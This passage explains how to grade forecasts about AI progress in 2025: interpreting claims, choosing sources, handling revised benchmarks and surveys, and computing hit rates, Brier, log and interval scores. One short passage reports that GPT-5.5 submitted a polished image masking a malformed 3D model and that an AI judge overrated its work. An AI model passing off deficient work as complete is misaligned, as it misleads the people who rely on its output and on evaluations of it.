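| 90% of code, strict | New code by all programmers | 10 September 2025 | False: partial figures near 30% |
| 90% of code, charitable | Lines merged at Anthropic | 10 September 2025 | False: about 50%; passed 90% in 2026 |
| "Essentially all" of the code | Either of the above | 10 March 2026 | Unscorable: "may", with no probability |
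| AI takes over the programmer's remaining tasks | Not stated | None ("eventually") | Unscorable |

The table leaves out the widest count, which includes scripts that people run once. Redwood Research argued that this isn't what people usually mean by the code an engineer has written. Nobody published a measurement of it for September 2025, so under this count the forecast would be scored "unsettled", not "true".

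The charitable reading needs limits, because a grader who tries hard enough can find a reading that makes almost any forecast come true. It has to fit the original words and must not have been true already when the forecast was made, which rules out the cloud count for Aschenbrenner. As with the inclusion rule, graders should ideally write both readings before they know the outcome. Otherwise, they should base the readings on what the forecaster said at the time. Amodei's "within Anthropic" is an acceptable charitable reading because the March transcript gives it some support, but his "on many teams" is not, because nothing in the transcript suggests it.

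When the two readings disagree, the success rate is best reported as a range. Suppose a grader has twenty forecasts, of which five are true on both readings, four only on the charitable one, eight on neither, and three can't be scored. The success rate among the seventeen scorable forecasts is then between 29% and 53%, and the grader reports the other three alongside it.

Rival forecasts have to be interpreted the same way for the comparison to be fair. Krishna's forecast of 20% to 30% had no date, so strictly it can't be scored, but he offered it as an answer to Amodei and could fairly be held to the same deadline. If the forecasts are read as covering everyone's code, Krishna was about right at that deadline. If they are read as covering only Anthropic's code, the share in September 2025 was probably around 50%, which is above Krishna's range and below Amodei's figure, but closer to Krishna's.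 A year later, the share at Anthropic was closer to Amodei's figure.

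## Establishing what had happened by 31 December 2025

Scoring a forecast against its resolution criteria requires finding evidence and deciding how far to trust it. For 2025, checking leaderboards was not enough. Several benchmark results changed after the year ended, and in November the US Census Bureau replaced the main question in its survey of business AI use.

### Fixing the source and the date

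Graders should choose the source before they look at the results, because when respectable sources disagree, a grader who has seen both can decide whether a forecast came true by picking one. Suppose someone had forecast that AI agents would do professional work as well as people by the end of 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mentions an OpenAI test of writing, web search and office administration on which models had come close to human quality. On the paper's own test, which consists of whole freelance projects, the best agent matched the professional 2.5% of the time.

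*What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a market about RE-Bench on the prediction site Manifold, settled the choice of source in advance by naming AI Digest's reported figure. A score exactly on the boundary between two answers would count for the higher one, and systems could use any tools that gave no unfair advantage over the human experts. The market would repeat any mistake AI Digest made, but that is still better than leaving the choice open, since bettors could read the rule beforehand.

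A question with a deadline of 31 December may not specify which period to measure. AI Digest asked forecasters what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by that date. Epoch AI reports about 0.625%, an average over several months. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, cites 1% for December alone.

Evidence also arrives late, so the grader needs a second date, after which new evidence no longer changes the verdict. A model that came out in December may have no score until spring. It seems fair to count that score if the model was public by 31 December and testers ran it with tools that existed then. Otherwise a forecaster loses points because the testing was done late.

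Sometimes the source needed to resolve a question disappears. AI Digest's survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the organisers left the question unresolved. That was the right decision, because anyone choosing a substitute would already have known the results.

Whatever happened after the verdict date goes in a second column, as Anthropic's 90% share of code did.

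### Benchmark scores that moved

Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project jointly published the outcomes for the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey. All five have weaknesses, some more serious than others.

| Benchmark | Result for the end of 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Minor: perhaps 5% to 10% of the questions are faulty |
| Cybench | 82% | One of 40 tasks missing; starting score set too low |
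| FrontierMath | 40.7% | Start and finish measured by different organisations |
| RE-Bench | 1.13 | Two of seven tasks missing |
| OSWorld | 72.6% | Most tasks changed during the year |

The worst case is OSWorld, where Epoch AI first reported a result of 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6% on the same web page. OpenAI had put the human success rate at 72.4%, so the revision turned a forecast that agents would match people on OSWorld in 2025 from a clear miss into a narrow hit. Neither verdict is reliable. According to Epoch AI's Greg Burnham, the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July and have since altered a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The human rate predates the July changes, so people might have scored higher or lower than 72.4% on the December version.

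The RE-Bench question in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* covered "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks". Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, but on only five of them. The survey's median forecast was 1.1, and the score on all seven would have fallen below that if the two missing tasks had averaged less than about 1.03. The highest achievable score varies by task from 1.25 to 2.53, so the ceiling for five tasks ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are left out. Nobody had run Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 on the benchmark, and either might have beaten Gemini. The evidence was no better in the middle of the year, when AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) gave a score for OpenAI's o4-mini that the organisers had read off a graph by eye, again for five tasks. The record therefore supports only a score of about 1.1 on five tasks.

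The missing task in Cybench matters less than the disputed starting score. Cotra notes that Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the 40 tasks and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%. Including the missing task would make the score either 80% or 82.5%. AI Digest told respondents that the best system had scored 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, as the organisers acknowledged in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Progress over the year was therefore 37 or 47 points, depending on the starting score. Anyone who compares forecasters with a simple rule such as "last year's score plus the usual gain" has to choose between the two starting scores first.

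FrontierMath has a similar fault. The final score of 40.7% comes from Epoch AI's tests, but the starting score of 24% came from OpenAI. Starting from Epoch AI's lower measurement of o3 raises the gain during 2025 from about 17 points to 22. The name also became ambiguous when Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier in the summer of 2025, so a December 2024 forecast about "FrontierMath" must refer to the first three tiers.

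SWE-bench Verified gives the firmest result of the five, but the wording still matters. Together, the models that Epoch AI has run have solved 87% of the issues, counting an issue as solved if at least one model solved it. Nobody asked forecasters to predict this combined figure, but one who guessed 88% might be tempted to cite it.

### The general problem of changing tests

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence of AI progress up to 12 August 2026, covering 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. Costa treats a score as jointly determined by the model, the benchmark, its version, the prompts or agent software around the model, the computing budget, the judge and the date. A change in any factor other than the model can therefore raise the score. If a forecast names only the benchmark, the grader has to decide the rest.

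METR has measured time horizons on two versions of its task suite, and the choice of version can affect the trend. Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons of seven models that METR had measured on both. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39; it would have been 1 if the new suite had lengthened every time horizon by the same proportion. On that estimate, if one model's time horizon is twice another's on the old suite, it is about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. A trend that mixes the two suites will therefore look steeper than it was on the old suite alone. The estimate is rough because it rests on only seven models, and Costa calculates that it would take about 31 models to detect a slope of 1.1 reliably.

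The evidence also comes from few sources, and 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record are from METR. If METR's tasks suit language models, every verdict that depends on them will be wrong in the same direction, and a grader who treats the 52 results as independent will be far too confident. The exact share means little, because Costa chose which systems to include and doesn't claim to cover them all.

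### How many firms and workers used AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best source for the share of American firms that use AI. It surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation, and each of the last four rounds of 2025 received about 20,000 responses. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that had done so rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the think tank EIG. The Bureau then broadened the question to AI use in "any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17.3%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the new wording, which let firms report using AI in marketing, finance or administration.

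Suppose someone had forecast in January 2025 that 15% of American firms would use AI by December. The forecast is true on the Census Bureau's new question and almost certainly false on the old one. It should be scored on the old question, which was in use when the forecast was made, but the last reading for that question is from September. At the previous year's pace of roughly four points, the share would have reached about 11% by December. The Bureau knew that changing the question would break the series. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports, without naming anyone, that a Census economist opposed the new wording for that reason. Ramp, which sells payment cards to businesses, favoured the change.

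Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of them. The table adds a later Census estimate from the working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

| What the survey counts | Share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services (Census, old question) | 10% | September 2025 |
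| Firms using AI in any business function (Census, new question) | 18% | December 2025 |
| The same, with firms weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers at firms whose executives report using language models | 54% | November 2025 |
| Workers at firms whose executives report using any AI | 78% | November 2025 |

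Allen thinks the estimates differ mainly because some surveys count firms and others count people. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most. But weighting the later Census estimate by employment raises it only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. Much of the rest probably comes from who answers and what they count as use. The 78% comes from senior executives, who Allen suggests may feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure. Census respondents may think that only substantial use counts, and about a tenth of them say they don't know.

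All of these figures measure any use of AI, which can be very little. Only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the week before the November survey. The executives' most common answer was up to one hour a week.

The largest gap in the 2025 record is that none of the three surveys separates agents from chatbots, so forecasts that a certain share of companies would run agents beyond the pilot stage by December 2025 can't be settled from official statistics. The Census figure does give a rough upper limit, because any firm that runs agents is using AI. If 18% of firms used AI at all, forecasts that most firms would be running agents were wrong. The limit is higher for large companies. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 37% among those with 250 or more employees, for the period up to May 2026.

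The Bureau's 2026 data also belong in the second column. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the overall share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20%, although around the turn of the year firms expected it to reach 22% within six months. Firms had predicted more accurately before. Allen found that their plans at the start of 2025 matched the share using AI at the end of June.

### Sales and signs of agent use

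Revenue is firmer evidence than survey answers, although it doesn't separate agents from other products either. Epoch AI puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30.4 billion for December 2025. The growth rate is less certain because it depends on the starting value. AI Digest gave forecasters a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI's corrected figure for December 2024 is $6.4 billion. Revenue grew 6.5-fold from the first figure or 4.8-fold from the second, which makes a large difference to the error of a forecast that revenue would triple.

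The clearest evidence that people were using agents comes from programming. The AI Futures Project quotes a statement from 2 September 2025 that Claude Code was already earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. By February 2026, Claude Code wrote roughly 4% of commits on GitHub, according to METR (2026). There is no comparable evidence for agents that book trips or order food, and neither the AI Futures Project nor Newport gives a number of users for them. Without that number, a forecast that such agents would have a million users can't be scored, though a forecast that they would "struggle" can still be judged correct from general impressions.

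### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to know how often an agent could do a whole paid job. They hired freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They kept 207 of the 550 samples, then added 33 from less common kinds of work. Each of the 240 projects consists of a written brief, the accompanying files and the professional's finished product. The subjects include game development, architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

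An agent gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its product with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. These rates equal six, five and four projects out of 240, so the ranking means little, but the low level is hard to dispute. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this gives little assurance about the few successes. When about 97% of products fail, two evaluators who each passed 3% of them at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

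The choice of projects probably lowers the rate in some ways and raises it in others. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that evaluators couldn't inspect in a browser, including back-end programming, which is close to what agents do best. They also left out projects that required talking to the client, which would have made the test harder. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on this and two similar benchmarks to rise with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could take over a profession.

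For the rate on 31 December rather than in October, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 2.5% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December. It also reports a combined rate of 3.3% for four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. The other three scored 2.5%, 2.9% and 4.2%, so Opus 4.5, also a 2025 model, must have scored between 3% and 4% if all four faced the same projects. A grader should therefore record 2.5% as the published result and note that a model already on sale could do slightly better. Both figures lead to the same verdict on any forecast that agents would be doing a substantial share of freelance work.

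The second column is very different. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed about a sixth of the projects. The Decoder reported the rate as 16.1%, and the Center now gives 15.8%. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains why the two rates differ. US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, and the Center calculated that the rate would be 14.6% if Fable 5 failed all the rest. These percentages fit 35 successes out of 218 at first and 38 out of 240 in the end.

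Part of the rise comes from a more generous test. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. GPT-5.5 also had the critic and reached only 6.3%, so the new setup can't explain the whole rise, but nobody has run the 2025 models under the 2026 conditions.

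The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on the earlier models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the 6.25% that people had passed, so settling forecasts with an automated judge risks a similar overstatement. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated image of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

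Among these projects, the agents' success rate was no lower on those that took humans longer. METR's time horizon relies on longer tasks being harder, which is true for programming but not for these projects.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

The Remote Labor Index counts jobs that an agent completes alone, but most people who used AI in 2025 worked alongside it. The relevant measure for them is uplift, meaning how much faster they work with AI than without it. The best evidence for that year is a randomized trial by METR (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

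The researchers recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done either with any AI tools the developer chose, or none, or without generative AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor, which includes an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, submitted the finished work to the project's usual review and reported how long it had taken.

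Earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes that developers submitted, and AI can raise both without helping developers get more done. In this study, each task existed before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed, so a longer solution did not count as more work.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

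S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saves time. The raw averages gave a slowdown of 34%. By chance, though, the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts of how long they would take without AI. A regression that corrects for this gave the published figure of 19%.

The researchers also collected forecasts of the result from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts outside the study. These experts knew the study's design, the projects and how many of the developers had used AI tools before, and they could earn at least $50 for an accurate forecast.

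| Who | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| Developers, forecast before each task | 24% less |
| Developers, estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The experts missed by almost 60 percentage points and got the direction wrong. The developers' forecasts were a little better, but they learned almost nothing from doing the tasks and still believed afterwards that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer and were mistaken only about how AI would affect the time.

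Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code it generated. They also produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed.

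Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five: developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how the project worked. They found evidence against six others, including cheating and the use of outdated models. Inexperience with Cursor also seems an unlikely cause. The 44% of developers who had used it before were slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

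The result is sound but narrow. With 16 developers, the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so it only just excludes no effect. Becker and colleagues say that AI could still help considerably on new, small or unfamiliar projects. Most importantly for a verdict on 31 December, the tools date from February to June 2025, so the trial can settle a forecast about experts on mature projects in the first half of the year, but not one about the end of the year.

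### The follow-up and what it can settle

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the result of its first trial. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the ten returning developers, allowing AI now cut the time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new ones, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

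METR published these numbers in February 2026 and advised against relying on them, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, presumably the ones where AI helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, and that its figures likely understated the gain.

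Asking people directly avoids the refusals but brings back the error that the first trial exposed. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The two can differ because people use AI for quick jobs, such as building a dashboard, that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. The median answer was three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Asked about March 2025, when the trial was finding a slowdown, the median respondent said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The survey and the trial covered different people and projects, so their results don't strictly conflict.

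METR has reasons to think the answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could inspect the public work of two respondents who claimed tenfold gains or more, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents were also unusual.

Experienced developers were probably working faster with AI by the end of 2025, but how much faster is unsettled. A forecast that AI would double their speed by December, halving the time per task, falls outside both intervals in the follow-up. A grader still can't mark that forecast false, because the tasks where a doubling was most likely are the ones developers kept out of the experiment.

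## Choosing and computing a score

The right score depends on how specific the forecast is. The State of AI Report's forecasts carry no probabilities, so a grader can only judge whether each one came true. McLau put a probability of 0.6 on an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, so a grader can also measure how much probability went to the wrong answer. AI Digest's respondents forecast numbers, and the obvious measure is how far those numbers were from the result.

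| What the forecaster gave | Score | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| A statement without a probability | Hit, partial or miss | Hit |
| A probability | Brier score or log score | 0 |
| A single number | Error | 0 |
| A range, such as an 80% interval | Interval coverage, over many ranges | The stated level, here 80% |

### Verdicts and hit rates

Graders usually combine verdicts into a hit rate:

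hit rate = (H + w · P) / N

H is the number of hits, P the number of partials, N the number of graded forecasts, and w the credit for a partial, usually 0 or 0.5. The choice of w can change the rate a lot. The State of AI Report's ten forecasts from 2025 had two hits and five partials, so their rate is 20% with no credit for partials and 45% with half credit.

Benaich's team defines a partial as a forecast that had the right direction but failed a specific condition, for instance by getting the size wrong. That definition is loose enough to include Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, since AI was writing about half of the merged code at Anthropic by then. A grader who uses partials should decide beforehand how close a forecast must be to count as one.

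A hit rate also rewards easy predictions. Suppose one person makes ten forecasts that each had a 90% chance of coming true, and nine do. Another makes ten that each had a 20% chance, and four come true. The first person's hit rate is more than twice as high, but they got only the expected number right, while the second got twice as many right as expected. If someone recorded probabilities at the time, the grader can subtract the expected number of hits from the actual number. GPT-5 Pro's estimate of the expected number for the State of AI Report was about three. The report had two full hits, and a shortfall of one could easily be bad luck.

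### The Brier score and the log score

For a set of yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes" on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower Brier score is better. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out that someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. It also explains that the formula Glenn Brier published in 1950 adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score. Anyone who compares Brier scores from two sources has to check that both use the same version.

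The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, here called q:

log score = −log₂ q

The logarithmic score is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. If the forecast gave an event probability p, then q is p if the event happened and 1 − p if it didn't. The score is in bits of surprise, so an outcome given a 50% probability scores one bit, 25% scores two, and 12.5% scores three. Some sources use natural logarithms (multiply by 1.44 to get bits), and Metaculus reverses the sign so that higher is better.

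These formulas may look needlessly complicated. But if the score were simply the probability given to the outcome, forecasters would do better by exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the example of rolling a six with a fair die. Under the simple rule, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, and a forecast of 5% scores 0.80. A scoring rule is called proper if nobody can expect to gain by stating a probability other than the one they believe. It is easy to check this for the Brier score. If the true chance is r, the expected score for a forecast of p is

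r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the expected score is lowest when p equals r.

The log score is proper too, but proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). The grader should therefore choose one score before computing anything. Metaculus chose the log score because it is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% and above 90%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

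Under the log score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, and no number of good forecasts can bring the average back down. Metaculus avoids this by allowing only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the loss on one yes-or-no question to about ten bits.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on earlier questions) had put the probability of this at 2.3%, and domain experts had put it at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

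The superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. Their log scores are −log₂ 0.023 = 5.4 bits and −log₂ 0.086 = 3.5 bits.

| Score | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Log score | 5.4 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Brier score if it had not happened | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Log score if it had not happened | 0.03 bits | 0.13 bits |

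Both groups have almost equally bad Brier scores, because both probabilities were close to 0 and the outcome was 1. The log score separates them more because it depends on the ratio of the probabilities. The experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters, so their log scores differ by log₂ 3.7, or 1.9 bits. If the forecasts had been 52.3% and 58.6%, the same 6.3-point gap would have produced a difference of less than 0.2 bits.

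The lower rows of the table show that the superforecasters' lower probability would have scored 0.1 bits better than the experts' if AI had fallen short, but it scored 1.9 bits worse because AI succeeded. The lower probability had the better expected score only if the true chance was below about 5%. One gold medal can't establish what the true chance was in 2022, but it is evidence. Anyone who had thought the two probabilities equally plausible should now favour the experts' by 3.7 to 1.

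### What Amodei's miss cost

Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's "three to six months" as a 65% chance that AI would be writing 90% of code by month six. That did not happen, so the forecast gave 35% to the actual outcome, for a log score penalty of −log₂ 0.35 = 1.5 bits. A forecaster who had given the claim 25% would have given 75% to the actual outcome, for a penalty of 0.4 bits. The Brier scores are 0.42 and 0.06, respectively.

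The 1.1 bits match Redwood Research's own estimate of its advantage, but Redwood Research made that estimate afterwards by guessing what probabilities it would have given. A grader shouldn't enter a reconstructed probability as a forecast. Nobody could have beaten Amodei by more than 1.5 bits here, because even a rival who was certain of the failure would have scored only zero.

The penalty depends heavily on the 65% figure. Someone could read "three to six months" as the middle 80% of the possibilities, with a 10% chance that it would take longer. The penalty for the miss would then be 3.3 bits. With a 50% chance by month six, it would be one bit. "I think we'll be there" sounds rather more confident than 65%, so Redwood Research's reading seems generous, but the wording alone isn't enough to determine the probability.

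### Errors in points, ratios and logarithms

The error of a numerical forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. Keeping the sign helps show whether the forecasts were too high or too low overall. AI Digest's median respondent was 7.1 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Averaging these errors with their signs gives −6.5 points, so the forecasts were too low on average. Averaging their sizes gives 13.6 points, which is how far off the forecasts typically were.

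Percentage points work well for scores in the middle of a fixed scale, but revenue and time horizons grow by multiplication. Suppose revenue reaches $30 billion. A forecast of half that misses by $15 billion and a forecast of double misses by $30 billion, although both are wrong by a factor of two. Taking logarithms first treats them equally:

log error = log₂(forecast / outcome)

The base-2 log error is −1 when a forecast is half the outcome and +1 when it is double. AI Digest's median forecast for the leading companies' annualized revenue was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The log error is therefore −0.93, since the forecast was slightly more than half the outcome.

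*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) explains why logarithmic scoring suits anything that grows exponentially. If two forecasters start from the same known value, the error in the logarithm equals the error in the growth rate multiplied by the elapsed time. Rescoring forecasts of COVID-19 in Europe on a logarithmic scale changed the ranking of the models and gave more weight to missing the start of an upswing. For time horizons, the log error also converts into time. If horizons double every 207 days, a forecast that is one doubling too high is about seven months early. The pace multiplier for scenarios uses a similar comparison of speeds.

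### Scores near a ceiling

Errors measured in percentage points are misleading near the top of a benchmark. Going from 40% to 50% removes a sixth of an AI system's failures, whereas going from 80% to 90% removes half of them. The forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was only 7.1 points above the outcome of 80.9%, but 19.1% of the issues remained unsolved, about 1.6 times the 12% that the forecast implied. Comparing failure rates, or the odds s/(1 − s) for a score s, shows this difference.

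A ceiling on benchmark scores also makes careless forecasts look accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how scores levelled off on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which many leading models bunched in the high 80s. Anyone who then forecast "high 80s" for the next model would have been within a few points without knowing anything about it. For such a benchmark, it is better to score forecasts of when models will reach the ceiling, or to use a harder test.

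Some forecasts can't come true. Epoch AI estimates the highest possible average score on the seven RE-Bench tasks at 1.82, yet some of AI Digest's respondents forecast a higher one. Epoch AI suspects from their explanations that they hadn't considered the limit, though they may have disputed it.

### Interval coverage

A forecaster who gives a range also makes a claim about uncertainty. Interval coverage checks this by counting how often the ranges contain the outcome:

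coverage = (1/N) · Σ 1[lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ]

N is the number of ranges, lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper ends of range i, yᵢ is the outcome, and the bracket is 1 if the outcome lies inside the range and 0 if not. For 80% intervals, coverage should be near 80%. Much lower coverage means the ranges were too narrow.

Epoch AI reports that the share of AI Digest respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 57.7% for revenue to 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified. Across the seven questions for which it gives figures, 702 of 906 intervals contained the outcome, or 77%. That is close to 80%, but it isn't strong evidence of good calibration, because all the intervals for a question were scored against the same outcome. The 111 revenue intervals, for example, amount to one test, and the 906 intervals amount to seven, some of them related.

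Overconfidence is sometimes visible before the outcome is known. Carlini (2025) asked blog readers for 90% intervals on how an AI system would rank in a programming contest by 2027. The intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer could fall within more than half of them.

Coverage is easy to game, and *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) notes that it is not a proper score. A forecaster can get exactly 80% by giving absurdly wide ranges on eight questions out of ten and absurdly narrow ones on the other two. The interval score prevents this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

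interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) · d

Here α is the probability the forecaster assigned to outcomes outside the interval, 0.2 for an 80% interval, and d is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end, or zero if the outcome is inside. Lower scores are better. If revenue was $30.4 billion, an 80% interval from $10 billion to $25 billion scores 15 + 10 × 5.4 = 69. An 80% interval from $8 billion to $40 billion contains the outcome, so it scores only its width, 32.

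These scores are in the units of the question, so scores in billions of dollars shouldn't be averaged with scores in benchmark points. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) compares AI forecasting systems within each question and builds its rankings from those comparisons.

### Baselines and skill scores

A score means little until someone compares it with what a simple rule would have achieved. Such a rule is called a baseline forecast. For numbers, the usual ones are "no change" and "the trend continues". For yes-or-no questions, the baseline might be 50%, or the share of similar events that happened in the past. The skill score measures the improvement:

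skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

Lower must be better for both scores, as with the Brier score or the size of an error. Perfect forecasts get 1, forecasts as good as the baseline get 0, and worse ones get a negative number.

A skill score depends on the baseline. Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.12 on events that happen 10% of the time. Against a baseline that always forecasts 50%, which scores 0.25, the skill is 0.52. Against one that always forecasts 10%, which scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on average, the skill is −0.33. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses the base rate as its baseline for weather, where long records supply it. Forecasters of AI agents rarely have such records, so scorers need to justify their choice of baseline.

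In AI Digest's survey, the skill score depends heavily on the baseline's starting value. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was off by 7.1 points. "No change" from 71.7%, the best score after OpenAI announced o3, would have been off by 9.2 points, which gives the median forecast a skill of 0.23. "No change" from the earlier 55.0% would have been off by 25.9 points, which gives a skill of 0.73. The fair baseline, for revenue as well as benchmarks, uses what was known when each person answered. Epoch AI found that many respondents had assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold in a year, so tripling is a reasonable trend to compare them with. The median revenue forecast has a skill of 0.12 against tripling from the survey's $4.7 billion and −0.29 against tripling from the corrected $6.4 billion, but Epoch AI made that correction only in hindsight.

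Skill scores become unstable when the baseline is almost right. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. The share went from about 0.45% to 0.625%, so the "no change" baseline was off by less than 0.2 points and the skill score is −6.9. If the December figure of 1% is used as the outcome, the score is −0.8. The forecast did worse than "no change" either way, but the size of the score means very little.

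Simple rules are often hard to beat. In the tournament with the Olympiad question, individual forecasters scored worse on average than both predicting "no change" and extending the past trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly.

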